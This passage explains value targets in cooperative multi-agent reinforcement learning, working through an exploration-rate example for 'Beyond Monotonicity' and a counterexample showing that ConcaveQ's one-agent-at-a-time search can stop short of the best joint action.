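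For this reason *Beyond Monotonicity* uses targets like those in SARSA, a relative of Q-learning. Each target uses the value of the joint action the team actually played next, so it needs no maximum. The method also averages returns computed over different numbers of steps, which smooths the targets.

These targets reflect the team's exploration as well as its best play. Suppose a team has learned to choose A in the 8/−12/0 game and explores with ε = 0.1. Its average reward there is 5.48, because one agent sometimes deviates and incurs the penalty. One step earlier, entering this state is worth about 5.42 on average, so a guaranteed 6 looks better, even though entering would be worth 7.92 if the team then acted greedily. At ε = 0.05 the average reward rises to 6.70 and the team would enter. The replay buffer adds to the problem because it holds choices made under older policies. The paper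 omits the usual correction for these older choices, because earlier work found that it often hurts deep networks.

The agents still have to choose separately after training, and the actions they each value most may not form the joint action with the highest learned value. Li and colleagues' ConcaveQ, which uses a concave mixing function instead of a monotonic one, therefore gives each agent a separate policy network to choose its actions. During training, ConcaveQ searches for the best joint action by improving one agent's action at a time while the others stay fixed. Li and colleagues state that this search reaches the global maximum because the mixing function is concave.

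That would be true if the agents could change their utilities smoothly, but they choose among a few separate actions. Let two agents each have a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B, and let the joint value be

Q₁ + Q₂ − 9 |Q₁ − Q₂|

This function is concave and gives the table (2, −8; −8, 0). If the search starts with both agents choosing B, changing either agent's action lowers the value from 0 to −8, so the search stops without reaching the joint action worth 2.
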